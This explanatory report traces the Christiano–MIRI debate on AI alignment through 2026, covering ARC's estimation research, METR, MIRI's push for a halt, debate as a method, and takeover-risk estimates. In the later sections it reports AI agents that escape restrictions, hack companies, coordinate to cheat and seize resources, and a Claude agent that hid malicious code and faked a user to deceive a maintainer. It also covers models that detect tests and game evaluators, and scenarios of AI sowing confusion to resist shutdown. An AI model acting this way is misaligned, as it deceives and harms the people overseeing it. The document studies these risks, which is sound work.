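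AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* describes a familiar disagreement over competitiveness, in which MIRI is more willing than Christiano to settle for an AI with very narrow abilities. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, from August 2022, records how far eight members of the team agreed with each of Yudkowsky's arguments. One of them said in the comments that most would think it unlikely that a pivotal act by a small group is necessary. The eight said they did not speak for DeepMind.

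In December 2022, Christiano and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI safety company Conjecture, looked for the cruxes of their disagreement. Alfour was pessimistic because he thought alignment researchers got too little feedback on whether their ideas worked. Christiano thought most approaches offered plenty of feedback. For instance, if a method depends on understanding a model's internals, researchers can test that understanding on a model too weak to cause a catastrophe.

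They then considered a planning AI whose proposals people score with help from a supervisor AI. Alfour doubted that the supervisor could judge plans more dangerous than any in its training. Christiano answered that the two would be parts of the same network and see the same data, and asked why the planner would master new situations if the supervisor could not. Alfour still worried that the planner would become part of a larger system, including its notes and tools, that pursued something nobody had intended. They agreed that even one model with the equivalent of pencil and paper could, in principle, disempower everyone without representing that plan internally. Christiano broadly agreed that methods such as adversarial training would not help with this.

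### How much the arguments prove

Some observers thought the two sides mainly disagreed about how much a plausible argument should count. Commenting on Christiano's interview with AI Impacts, Shah wrote that MIRI considered its arguments very strong, while Christiano found them plausible but far from conclusive. Christiano's greater uncertainty alone was enough to make him much more optimistic.

More recent accounts return to this point, though they discuss AI risk in general more than Christiano's proposals. The founders of Mechanize, an AI company, objected that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory made predictions only about future superintelligence, so nobody could test it on earlier systems. In a later interview with Wiblin, Shah, by then head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said that no particularly compelling argument showed that AI would end up misaligned by default, but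 he thought the existing arguments were suggestive enough to justify a lot of work on preventing it. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argued that the fundamental danger was the power that superintelligence would give people, whether or not it escaped their control. If so, much of the danger could remain even if Christiano and MIRI succeeded at alignment.

| Source | Proposed crux | Response from Christiano or Yudkowsky |
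|---|---|---|
| Armstrong | Whether "preserving alignment" means anything, and whether H can avoid manipulation | Christiano doubted one objection and suspected a miscommunication |
| Zhu, *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* | Whether corrigibility is easy to learn and strengthens itself | Christiano endorsed the account; Yudkowsky disputed the claim |
| AI Impacts | Whether safe AI must be competitive | Christiano was the person interviewed |
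| Hubinger | No single crux; four separate tests | Christiano commented on a draft |
| Shah, Alignment Newsletter | Whether AI can improve alignment research before it is dangerous | Yudkowsky corrected the draft and said it could not |
| Alexander, Astral Codex Ten | Takeoff speed | Christiano told him he saw a one-third chance of a fast takeoff |
| *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* | Whether a pivotal act is necessary | None known |
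| Christiano and Alfour | Feedback, AI supervisors and systems larger than one model | Christiano took part |
| Kosoy | Takeoff speed, prosaic alignment and standards of argument | None known |
| Nielsen | Whether the danger is loss of control or power itself | None known |

### Why the summaries did not end the dispute

The crux outsiders named most often was whether AI can give decisive help before it becomes dangerous. Shah, Ngo and Alexander all stated versions of it. This question also explains much of the interest in takeoff speed, which determines how long people could use such help.

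In the discussion with Alfour, Christiano described a way to test part of the disagreement. An overseer would correct an AI whenever it tried to cheat. Researchers would then make the AI more capable and see whether it went straight from good behavior to disabling its overseer, with no failed attempts in between. Christiano thought that seeing this happen would persuade the leading AI companies to slow down. A negative result would be weaker evidence, because the AI might not yet be smart enough to recognize an opportunity to disable its overseer.

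Other cruxes are harder to test in time. Christiano defined takeoff speed in measurable terms, but no one can apply his definition until world output starts doubling within a few years. People can measure how much companies spend on alignment, which Christiano expected to be 5 to 50% of their total investment and Alfour expected to be 1 to 5%, but they also disagreed about which work would count. Experiments can't settle disagreements about standards of argument, and a record of forecasts helps only if the two sides make different predictions.

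Misunderstanding was another obstacle. A reader of the 2018 exchange observed that most of its progress came from Christiano vetoing Yudkowsky's interpretations of his plan, which was slow because there are many more wrong interpretations than right ones. Another commenter thought the two men meant quite different things by "corrigibility". If so, their differing claims about whether it was easy to learn could both be true.

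Even a perfect summary might not have changed either man's mind, because neither relied on a single crux. Yudkowsky had rejected talk of a "main argument" and told Ngo that removing five reasons for failure does little good if two harder ones remain. Christiano already gave substantial weight to the possibility of a fast takeoff and to the possibility that alignment would need constant extra work, but he was still much more hopeful than Yudkowsky.

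## What each organization did after 2021

Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) (Sizov 2026, InternetUA), where he continued his worst-case research. MIRI had just lost confidence in its own technical program, and by 2024 its first priority was persuading governments to halt the development of more powerful AI.

### Estimates that people can revise

ARC's 2021 report on the diamond in the vault did not give a method that worked in every case. ARC then studied the more general question of how to judge what a network will do from its structure instead of from tests. Most facts about a large network are probably too messy to prove, so ARC looked for something weaker than a proof, which it called a heuristic argument. A heuristic argument starts with a rough estimate, which is revised whenever someone points out structure it ignored.

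Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out the idea in a 2022 paper, *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*. The presumption is that two quantities are unrelated until someone shows a connection between them. The default estimate for the average of their product is therefore the product of their averages:

E[*XY*] = E[*X*] × E[*Y*].

Mathematicians reason this way about twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. Near one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. If the primality of *n* told us nothing about *n* + 2, both would be prime about 0.52% of the time. The estimate then changes as someone points out connections:

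| What the estimate takes into account | Chance that *n* and *n* + 2 are both prime |
|---|---|
| How common primes are | 0.52% |
| If *n* is odd, so is *n* + 2 | 1.05% |
| How multiples of 3 are spaced | 0.79% |
| The same for every larger prime | 0.69% |

Nobody has proved that the last figure stays accurate forever, but it agrees well with actual counts.

The same reasoning could apply to a network that does something disastrous only when two of its internal units switch on together. If each unit is on for one input in 1,000, the default estimate is that both are on for one input in a million, so 10,000 tests would almost certainly miss the behavior. If someone then shows that both units respond to the same feature, the estimate rises to as much as one in 1,000.

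ARC hoped to apply such arguments to the vault. Researchers would first explain that the AI ordinarily predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond is there. If a thief fakes the picture, the AI makes the same prediction for a different reason, and the ordinary explanation no longer accounts for it. People could treat that as a warning even without knowing what the thief had done.

The 2022 paper listed properties that a good general procedure for making these estimates should have, but no known candidate had them all. One difficulty is that a dishonest adviser could point out only the connections that make a network look safe. An estimator that accepts every valid observation might then become less accurate with each one it accepts.

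### Whether every coincidence has an explanation

The approach also assumes that explanations exist. In 2025 Neyman stated a version of this assumption precisely enough for mathematicians to work on, and ARC called it the computational no-coincidence conjecture. It concerns reversible circuits, which scramble a string of 3*n* bits in a way that can be undone.

If *n* = 10, each string has 30 bits, and about a million inputs end in ten zeros. A randomly built circuit should turn about one in 1,024 of these, or roughly 1,000 inputs, into outputs that also end in ten zeros. The chance of no such case is around *e*⁻¹⁰²⁴, so if a particular circuit has none, something about the way it is built must prevent them.

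According to the conjecture, there is a fast checking program that works as follows:

- For every circuit with no such case, some reasonably short explanation convinces the checker.
- For at least 99% of random circuits, no explanation convinces it.

The explanation doesn't have to be a proof, because the checker is allowed to be wrong about a few random circuits. ARC conjectured that such an explanation always exists but did not prove it. If the conjecture is false, a network could behave in an extremely improbable way without any explanation that anyone could write down and check, and ARC's plan would lack what it depends on.

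### Estimating without running the network

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) was the program's clearest success. Christiano was one of its two senior authors. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The usual way to estimate its average output is to run it on many random inputs. For some networks, Wu and colleagues found a method that takes less computation and doesn't require running the network.

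For example, suppose a single unit passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with 0. If its inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. An estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06.

For a whole network, the method summarizes the distribution of the units' values using cumulants, which it updates layer by layer. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones describe how values vary together, and higher-order ones measure departures from a bell curve. Joint cumulants are zero when quantities are independent, so ignoring those above some order *K* is a form of the presumption of independence. Raising *K* captures more structure but requires more computation.

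In a network with *n* units per layer, the two methods need roughly the following computing time to reach a typical error of ε:

- **Random sampling:** *n*²/ε²
- **Cumulants:** *n*/ε²

The second method is faster by a factor of *n*, ignoring constants. This is the kind of result Christiano wanted from safety methods, because it takes less computation than the standard practice. The theorem assumes random weights, a fixed number of layers, an error target no larger than about 1/*n* and a restricted class of units.

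In experiments with 256 units per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for the same error. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, they started to do worse than sampling at the highest setting of *K*. These figures count arithmetic operations, but a small share of the operations takes up most of the running time in ARC's existing code.

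The results for rare events are the most relevant to safety. In 2018 Christiano worried that each new catastrophic failure would be harder to find than the last. If an event is rarer than about one in 5,695, estimating its probability from 5,695 random samples is less accurate than guessing that it never happens. With similar computation, ARC's method had a typical error below 30% for events 100 times rarer. Wu and colleagues hope to train networks on such estimates, so that a network could learn to avoid a disaster that never occurred during training.

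They have not shown that this works for a useful AI. Training gives a network a structure that random weights lack, and a hidden aim would have to be in that structure. When they used the method to train a tiny network to copy another, the tiny network learned well but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. They suspect that the estimates get worse as soon as the weights stop being random. They also don't know how to match sampling for very deep networks, or for narrow ones when the estimate has to be very precise.

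Wu and colleagues nevertheless repeat a bold conjecture that ARC made in 2025, that reasoning about a network's mechanism can estimate its behavior at least as well as any other method. The conjecture assumes that whoever makes the estimate can see how training produced the network. If it is right, someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. Researchers mostly cannot yet make estimates like this for trained networks.

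### The evaluations team that became METR

Christiano also thought that clear evidence of danger might persuade companies and governments to act. In 2022 ARC started a team to look for such evidence. Its leader, Beth Barnes, had worked with Christiano on debate.

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the team tested whether early versions could copy themselves to other computers, acquire money and avoid being shut down. OpenAI reported that they were ineffective at this. The work needed different skills from theoretical research, and in late 2023 the team became an independent nonprofit called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research).

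By November 2026 METR, which began as a team inside ARC, was reporting on how far Anthropic had automated its own AI research. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, took the report as substantial evidence that superintelligence was less than two years away. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Christiano also cited a METR finding about Anthropic when he explained why his views on the urgency of the problem had changed.

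### Christiano in government and at OpenAI

In April 2024 the US Commerce Department announced that Christiano would be head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. His job was to design and run tests of advanced AI for abilities that could threaten national security, and to advise on reducing the risks. He later returned to ARC, and was its head at the time of his interview in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

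On 9 September 2026, Christiano announced that he was joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI. He would serve on its Safety and Security Committee, which, according to Sizov, has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI companies might soon automate their own research and lose control of the result, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make this risk acceptable. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably if it "rises to the occasion". He did not mean his decision to endorse the company's safety practices, and he asked outsiders to judge every developer by behavior they could verify.

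Christiano expected an acceptable level of safety to require coordination within and between countries. But he thought one company could still do a lot alone, for instance by slowing down when necessary, publishing evidence about its risks and working toward shared standards. This fits his earlier preference for partial measures over a pivotal act. His position depends, though, on the committee using its authority, and he had only just joined it in September 2026.

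### MIRI runs out of time

MIRI began to change direction in the last weeks of 2020. Three years earlier, it had started a research program that it kept mostly private. Soares hoped to find practical foundations for building an alignable AI without relying on gradient descent. If the program had succeeded, MIRI could have avoided the opaque networks that worried it in Christiano's plan.

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He could not tell whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue the research. MIRI's leaders remained just as pessimistic about the alternatives other people were pursuing.

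Part of the reason was the pace of the work. In 2014 MIRI could argue for putting theory first without assuming that powerful AI was close. By 2020 Soares thought the field had a deadline and that a project too slow to meet it should be abandoned. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the fall of 2023, their median estimate of the time until AGI was nine years.

In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon (2024), who had recently become MIRI's chief executive, describes 2021 and 2022 as a period when MIRI searched for better plans and held its published conversations with Christiano and others. In 2023, MIRI decided to put policy and public communication ahead of research. GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they expected, which made them think world-destroying AI might need few new ideas. Meanwhile, the public and policymakers took the danger more seriously than MIRI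 had predicted. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader opened by asking participants how likely they thought doomsday was.

MIRI's new aim was an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. If governments would not agree to that yet, Bourgon wanted them to build an "off switch", the laws and technical means they would need to stop a dangerous project later. He wrote that such efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan MIRI knew of looked worse.

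One staff member dissented in the same document. This person thought MIRI's advantage was still research, and wanted more of it to go into safety standards and technical arguments aimed at regulators, government scientists and the people who run AI companies. The dissenter expected influencing companies to achieve more than new regulation over the next one to three years, a position closer to Christiano's approach than to the one MIRI chose.

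In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) said more bluntly that the objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. At the end of the year, MIRI (2024) had about $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, but did not know whether the donors who had funded its alignment research would fund this new work.

### Governance research and a bestseller

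MIRI did not stop doing technical work altogether. It kept a small amount of alignment research and set up a Technical Governance Team to study how countries could control AI. *Summary AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* outlines a paper the team published in May 2025, which compares four courses the world might take:

- **Off switch and halt:** countries jointly build the means to shut down dangerous AI, and may then stop frontier development entirely.
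- **US national project:** the United States races to build superintelligence and to control AI development everywhere else.
- **Light touch:** governments mostly leave companies alone.
- **Threat of sabotage:** countries hold each other back by threatening to disrupt rival projects.

The team concluded that only the first avoids catastrophe. It developed Bourgon's slogan of an off switch into a set of research questions, such as how one country could verify that another had stopped.

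Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the general public. It came out on 16 September 2025 and became a bestseller. A separate introduction, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), makes mostly the same arguments that Yudkowsky had pressed on Christiano for years. The audience was new, and so was the conclusion that governments should act before anyone had solved the technical problem.

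In January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman held up the book in the chamber. That May, Bourgon discussed an international agreement on a podcast (Greenberg 2026, *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?*). In September Soares, by then MIRI's president, used *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026) to urge the public to act on the warning signs. These events suggest that MIRI had found an audience, but no major power had agreed to the halt it wanted.

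### Where their work overlaps

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) look back on a summer in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped their restrictions and hacked other companies. They link to an investigation by METR as evidence that this was much worse than OpenAI first disclosed. MIRI's campaign thus draws on evidence from an organization that Christiano helped create. An international halt would need more evidence of this kind, because governments would have to measure what AI systems can do and check what companies are doing.

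The two sides also moved closer on politics. MIRI began asking governments for restrictions, an approach that Christiano had already preferred to a pivotal act in 2022, though MIRI did not credit him with the idea. Bourgon wrote that until recently MIRI had placed much more hope in a solution that used aligned AI. MIRI gave up on the technical route mainly because it thought time was running out.

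In its theoretical work, ARC tries to estimate a network's behavior without running it. The goal, as in MIRI's 2014 agenda, is more assurance than tests can give. But MIRI wanted to design a system people could understand, while ARC starts with the kind of network that companies already build.

They disagree most about who should finish solving alignment. Bourgon says that Soares and Yudkowsky both think humans should not try to align superintelligence at their current level of intelligence. They would rather leave alignment to people who have first become smarter, perhaps by running copies of human minds on computers. Christiano, in Patel's summary, hopes that AIs will work out the solution while they are rapidly improving. Soares and Yudkowsky's plan needs a halt long enough to enhance human intelligence, while Christiano's needs AIs that people can trust with alignment research before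 anyone has fully solved alignment.

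## 2023 to 2026: how the stated positions on safety and competitiveness moved

Christiano now rates the danger from AI much higher than he did while he was developing amplification. In August 2019 he told AI Impacts that failure to align AI made the future about 10% worse in expectation. He admitted he had made the number up and would probably give a different one next time.

Christiano's 10% figure is an average loss of value, so a 10% chance of losing everything and a 20% chance of losing half would both produce it. It covers only one kind of accident, in which people try to build an AI that does what they want and get one that isn't trying to. He left out most other worries about AI. He thought the loss would be above 10% if powerful AI came soon.

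He was relatively optimistic because he saw several "saving throws", a term for dice rolls that let a player in a role-playing game escape harm. There might be no serious problem, though he gave two-to-one odds that there was one. If there was, people might cope with it as it arose, find a theoretical solution beforehand, or decline to build the dangerous systems. He thought even an unaligned AI was "probably not that bad". He knew these chances were linked, since a society too incompetent to solve the problem would probably also fail to coordinate.

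Christiano would have come close to MIRI's pessimism if he had discovered both that the problem was practically insoluble and that nobody would ever be able to show this more convincingly than MIRI already could. Clear evidence of danger mattered so much to him because most people don't want to build something that destroys what they value.

In June 2022, Christiano estimated a roughly 20% probability of losing control to AI, without giving a deadline. His AI timelines were the same in 2023 as in 2022.

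### The estimates of November 2026

Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, on three nights in Toronto from 9 November 2026. Paul Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his opening claim that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems with their own goals would run the world, and anyone trying to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition does not require it.

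A week later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a long interview in which Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, gave figures for the coming year. The estimates measure different things:

| Date | Estimate | What it measures | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 10% | Expected loss of the future's value from failing to align AI | None |
| 2022 | About 20% | Humanity losing control to AI, at any time | None |
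| November 2026 | "Something like a coin flip" | Takeover within three years | Development goes as fast as possible |
| November 2026 | Nearer 10% than 1% | Takeover within one year | None |
| November 2026 | Significantly above 10% | Takeover within one year | Developers take no precautions that slow them much |
| November 2026 | About one in three | Superintelligence within one year | No slowdown |

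The 2026 figures are consistent with each other. A 50% risk spread evenly over three years is about 21% a year, which fits "significantly above 10%" for the first year at full speed. He also told his Toronto audience that much of the risk lay further out. The last two rows imply that he sees more than a 30% chance of a takeover if superintelligence arrives within the year (0.10 divided by 0.33). This assumes that a takeover that soon would require superintelligence.

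He hoped the three-year risk was below one half because he hoped governments would intervene, but he still called it exceptionally high. He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die. The most likely cause can still have a probability below one half, so this is a weaker claim than the one in Wells's subtitle, that AI will probably kill most people.

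Part of the increase follows from his 2019 view that an early arrival would make things worse, because his timelines have since shortened from a 15% chance by 2030 to a one-in-three chance within a year. But he has also lost some confidence that people will find a solution in time. In 2019 he saw at least a one-in-three chance that people would solve AI safety on paper in advance. According to Patel's summary of the 2026 interview, better graders and fixes for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task) will help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

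Those are Patel's words, and they do not rule out that a combination of approaches could do better. As an illustration, if three independent approaches each had a 40% chance of working, there would be a 78% chance that at least one worked. In practice, the approaches might all fail for the same reason, as Christiano had said of his saving throws. For instance, an AI that recognizes when people are testing it could defeat several methods at once.

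### What changed his view

According to Constantin, Christiano pointed to two recent developments: AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, and METR had reported its finding about Anthropic. He told his Toronto audience that the previous three to six months had been extremely alarming and looked roughly like what one might expect shortly before something very bad.

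Christiano's main short-term worry is that companies are automating AI research itself, according to a passage quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Automation gives them more and better researchers, who then build the next AI faster. Christiano thought it urgent to find out whether people were three, six or twelve months from an AI that could overthrow the government. In his 2021 argument with Yudkowsky, he had used the same feedback loop to argue that people would get about two years' warning.

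Christiano shortened his horizon in response to public signs of acceleration, which a gradual takeoff should produce, so the change does not by itself show that Yudkowsky was right about a sudden jump. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thought that, apart from the timing, Christiano was describing a world remarkably close to one he might have described in 2016.

In 2019 Christiano had also named the kinds of evidence he was waiting for. One was an AI that, despite some effort to prevent it, behaved well only so that it could betray people later. Another was whether AIs would learn to exploit things their overseers didn't know. Some of what he told his audience in Toronto comes close to this evidence. Shivaune Field's *‘Sock puppets’* (2026) reports his example of a Claude agent that posted malicious code on GitHub during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. When a maintainer of the software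 stood in its way, the agent tried to hide what it had done and invented a second user to support its request.

The agent deceived someone to finish an assigned task. This falls short of the long-planned betrayal Christiano had described, but it shows that a model will lie to a person who could stop it. In the third lecture, he said that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust their behavior to what they think the evaluator wants (reported in Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). That weakens any plan that relies on finding failures before release, including the adversarial training he favored in 2018.

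He had once counted on institutions as well. In the second lecture he described how an AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether AI had caused the crisis or officials or technology companies were abusing their power. Clear evidence was supposed to help people refuse to build dangerous AI, but in this scenario the AI would have a reason to keep the evidence unclear.

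### A pause on better algorithms

Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms for pre-training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and for reinforcement learning until they can protect those algorithms. According to Constantin, Christiano's reasons are that algorithmic ideas spread easily even without theft and that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. The intruders reached the companies' internal messages or OpenAI's shared code, with enough access to take most of the algorithmic work.

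Christiano mainly worries about what happens if a company later needs to slow down for safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it is a year ahead of a foreign rival and stops for six months. If its secrets are safe, it is still six months ahead when it resumes. If the rival steals its models and methods on the first day, the rival can use those six months to pull ahead, so the company has a strong incentive not to stop at all. He therefore considers the present course bad for US national security as well as for safety.

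He thought the repairs would take months at least, and possibly six to twelve. He conceded that few people shared his view. He thought a pause was reasonably likely to happen if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, but that would still leave Google and the Chinese companies.

This is very different from Christiano's position in 2018, when he called a safe method that ran ten times slower "almost totally doomed". In an interview with 80,000 Hours that year, he imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that nobody can follow. People who refuse such designs permanently give up a large share of what their AI could do. Amplification was meant to spare them the choice between that loss and trusting a design they can't evaluate.

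The change seems to reflect new circumstances more than new principles. Christiano wanted safe methods to be competitive because he expected careless developers to overtake careful ones, and his argument about theft rests on the same expectation. By 2026 he had no method that was both competitive and trustworthy, and perhaps a year to find one. Delay had become the more realistic way to relieve the competitive pressure, though it depends on a kind of cooperation he had tried not to rely on.

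Geoffrey Irving, who worked with Christiano on the 2018 debate proposal, told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June 2026 that during a temporary pause developers could perhaps use safer algorithms that were two to ten times slower. A tenfold slowdown that would ruin one company in a race might be tolerable if everyone had stopped racing. But the slow method would have to compete again when the pause ended, so Christiano's old standard would still apply to any method meant for use afterward.

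Irving wanted governments to act at once, and thought fewer than ten company heads and political leaders could slow development substantially. He did not expect a pause to stop economic growth, since people had barely begun to learn how to use the models they already had. He accepted that the world would lose some benefits from stronger models and preferred that to "massively rolling the dice". He also complained that the heads of AI companies wanted only steps that others would take too.

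### Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025 and 2026

MIRI's leaders did not give comparable percentages, but in 2025 Bensinger and colleagues, including Yudkowsky and Soares, wrote that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. They gave no deadline. The closest figure from Christiano is the 30% or more implied by his estimates for the coming year, but that figure is for AI takeover, which some people might survive. The two sides still disagree widely, but less than in 2022.

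Bensinger and colleagues were uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would have been moderately surprised if it took two decades. They argued that AI would not stay at human level for long, citing Go programs, which went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Go has a clear winner and a program can play itself millions of times, so the comparison fits mathematics and programming better than politics. Automated AI research, the danger Christiano stressed in 2026, could also shorten the period of human-level AI.

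In September 2026, a year after their book came out, Yudkowsky and colleagues reviewed the events since. They described groups of AI agents at OpenAI that coordinated to cheat on tasks and obtain resources and internet access. The agents chose leaders, pressured one another and sacrificed themselves for the group. Yudkowsky had predicted in his 2022 list that AIs would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. His prediction was about superintelligences with different aims, and agents working inside one company may have had much the same aims, so the summer's events support only part of it. They still count against any plan that relies on AIs to report on each other.

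### Yudkowsky and Irving in August 2026

Yudkowsky raised the same concern with Irving in a 90-minute conversation at ILIAD III, an alignment conference. Irving had by then worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, and was chief scientist of Resolution, a new alignment research nonprofit. To begin, each stated a belief and the other raised a hand to show how strongly he disagreed (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). When Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions", Irving signaled high disagreement.

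Irving is not optimistic by ordinary standards. He had told Reed in June that he expected superintelligence in two to three years, though it might take ten or twenty. He described the leading companies' plans as a mix of training models to have good character, having models supervise each other, and watching them closely. He thought this could work, but that nobody had a strong argument that it would, because all the evidence came from models that were not yet superhuman.

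Irving did not trust an AI's good behavior to carry over to new kinds of tasks. At DeepMind he had worked on Sparrow, a chatbot that mostly answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. When the team then trained it to write poetry, it readily produced horribly racist poems. Irving expected the move from human-level to superhuman AI to be a similar shift. He therefore shares much of Yudkowsky's concern about generalization, but thinks research can still address it.

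Resolution plans to use mathematical models and scaled-down experiments to reproduce the problems that arise when an AI is smarter than its overseers. Irving hopes to learn which families of methods fail when they face particular obstacles, so that developers can abandon them. This approach resembles Christiano's search for counterexamples, although Irving puts more weight on experiments.

Much of the discussion in August was about whether people could judge debates between AIs well enough to learn how to align a superintelligence. Yudkowsky gives his side in *Cat-Belling Problems* (2026), an essay he mostly wrote in 2021. He asked what happens if human judges accept some bad steps in an argument because they tend to make the same mistake. Combining many judgments removes random errors but not shared ones.

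If 101 people vote on one step and each has an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if the step contains a mistake that has a 60% chance of fooling each of them, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time, and a larger group will be wrong more often.

Yudkowsky then asked more precisely what judges need besides freedom from systematic bias, since judges who flipped coins would have that and still be useless. By his account, Irving called it a good question and said he might need to get back to him. Several people at the conference later told Yudkowsky that this exchange had changed their minds.

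One possible reply is that an honest debater can choose which step to contest, so the judges only have to be reliable about a step that exposes the mistake. Yudkowsky considers a similar idea, where people ask a question in three different ways and most of the versions get the right answer, but he doubts that such versions always exist. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025), which Irving co-wrote, had already listed "good human input" among the things debate needs, along with a solution to obfuscated arguments and guarantees that training explores enough. Yudkowsky was asking how good the input has to be, and whether people can supply it.

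The experiment by Carro and colleagues partly supports each man. Judges did worse than coin flips before watching AIs debate and better afterwards, so debate can correct mistakes that many people share. But the improvement was averaged over all topics, and most people may still have been wrong about some of them.

Irving explained to Reed why he finds opposing AIs promising, using a story about Lyndon Johnson. As majority leader of the US Senate, Johnson would wait until enough opponents had left the chamber and then call the vote. An equally skillful rival could have explained this tactic to the other senators, who would then have changed the rule. Johnson's trick is easy to recognize once someone points it out, but Yudkowsky's question is about tricks that most of the senators would still consider fair after hearing them explained.

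In the essay he compares debate to a spaceship drive that supposedly produces thrust without pushing anything backwards. Every part of the drive conserves momentum, so the whole drive must too, and an inventor who disagrees should start by naming the part that doesn't. He wanted Irving to name the part of debate that turns unreliable judgments into reliable ones. The comparison is useful as a demand for clarity, but physicists know that momentum is conserved in every interaction, while nobody has proved that biased people can't reach reliable conclusions together. Scientists have sometimes corrected errors that nearly all of them shared, usually with the help of experiments.

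Yudkowsky makes the same demand of anyone who plans to build more capable AIs and have them solve alignment, which Christiano also hopes for. Developers can easily check whether an AI has become more capable, and can automate the search for improvements. Yudkowsky says that no public proposal explains how they would check whether an AI's answers about alignment are honest or correct. Irving noted in June that developers notice when an experiment produces a weak model and can try again, but that a serious enough alignment failure may be irreversible.

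### Positions in 2018, 2022 and 2026

| | 2018 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Christiano on safety** | Amplification has hard open problems, but none known to be fatal | Roughly 20% risk of losing control to AI; no existing plan is good enough | Takeover risk nearer 10% than 1% in the next year alone; no single approach has better than even odds |
| **Christiano on competitiveness** | Safe AI must cost almost nothing extra; ten times slower is nearly hopeless | Safe methods should still be competitive; government restrictions are likelier to work than a pivotal act | Companies should stop improving training algorithms until they can secure them |
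| **Yudkowsky and Soares on safety** | Yudkowsky: amplification fails unless its builders already have an aligned superintelligence | Yudkowsky: alignment is possible in principle, but people will probably fail on the one try they get | Extinction is the expected outcome with current methods; Yudkowsky: alignment is beyond current institutions |
| **Yudkowsky and Soares on competitiveness** | Yudkowsky: one careful project with a lead could afford a slowdown of about 20 times | Yudkowsky: the leading project must use its lead for a pivotal act | Nobody should be racing; governments should halt development everywhere |
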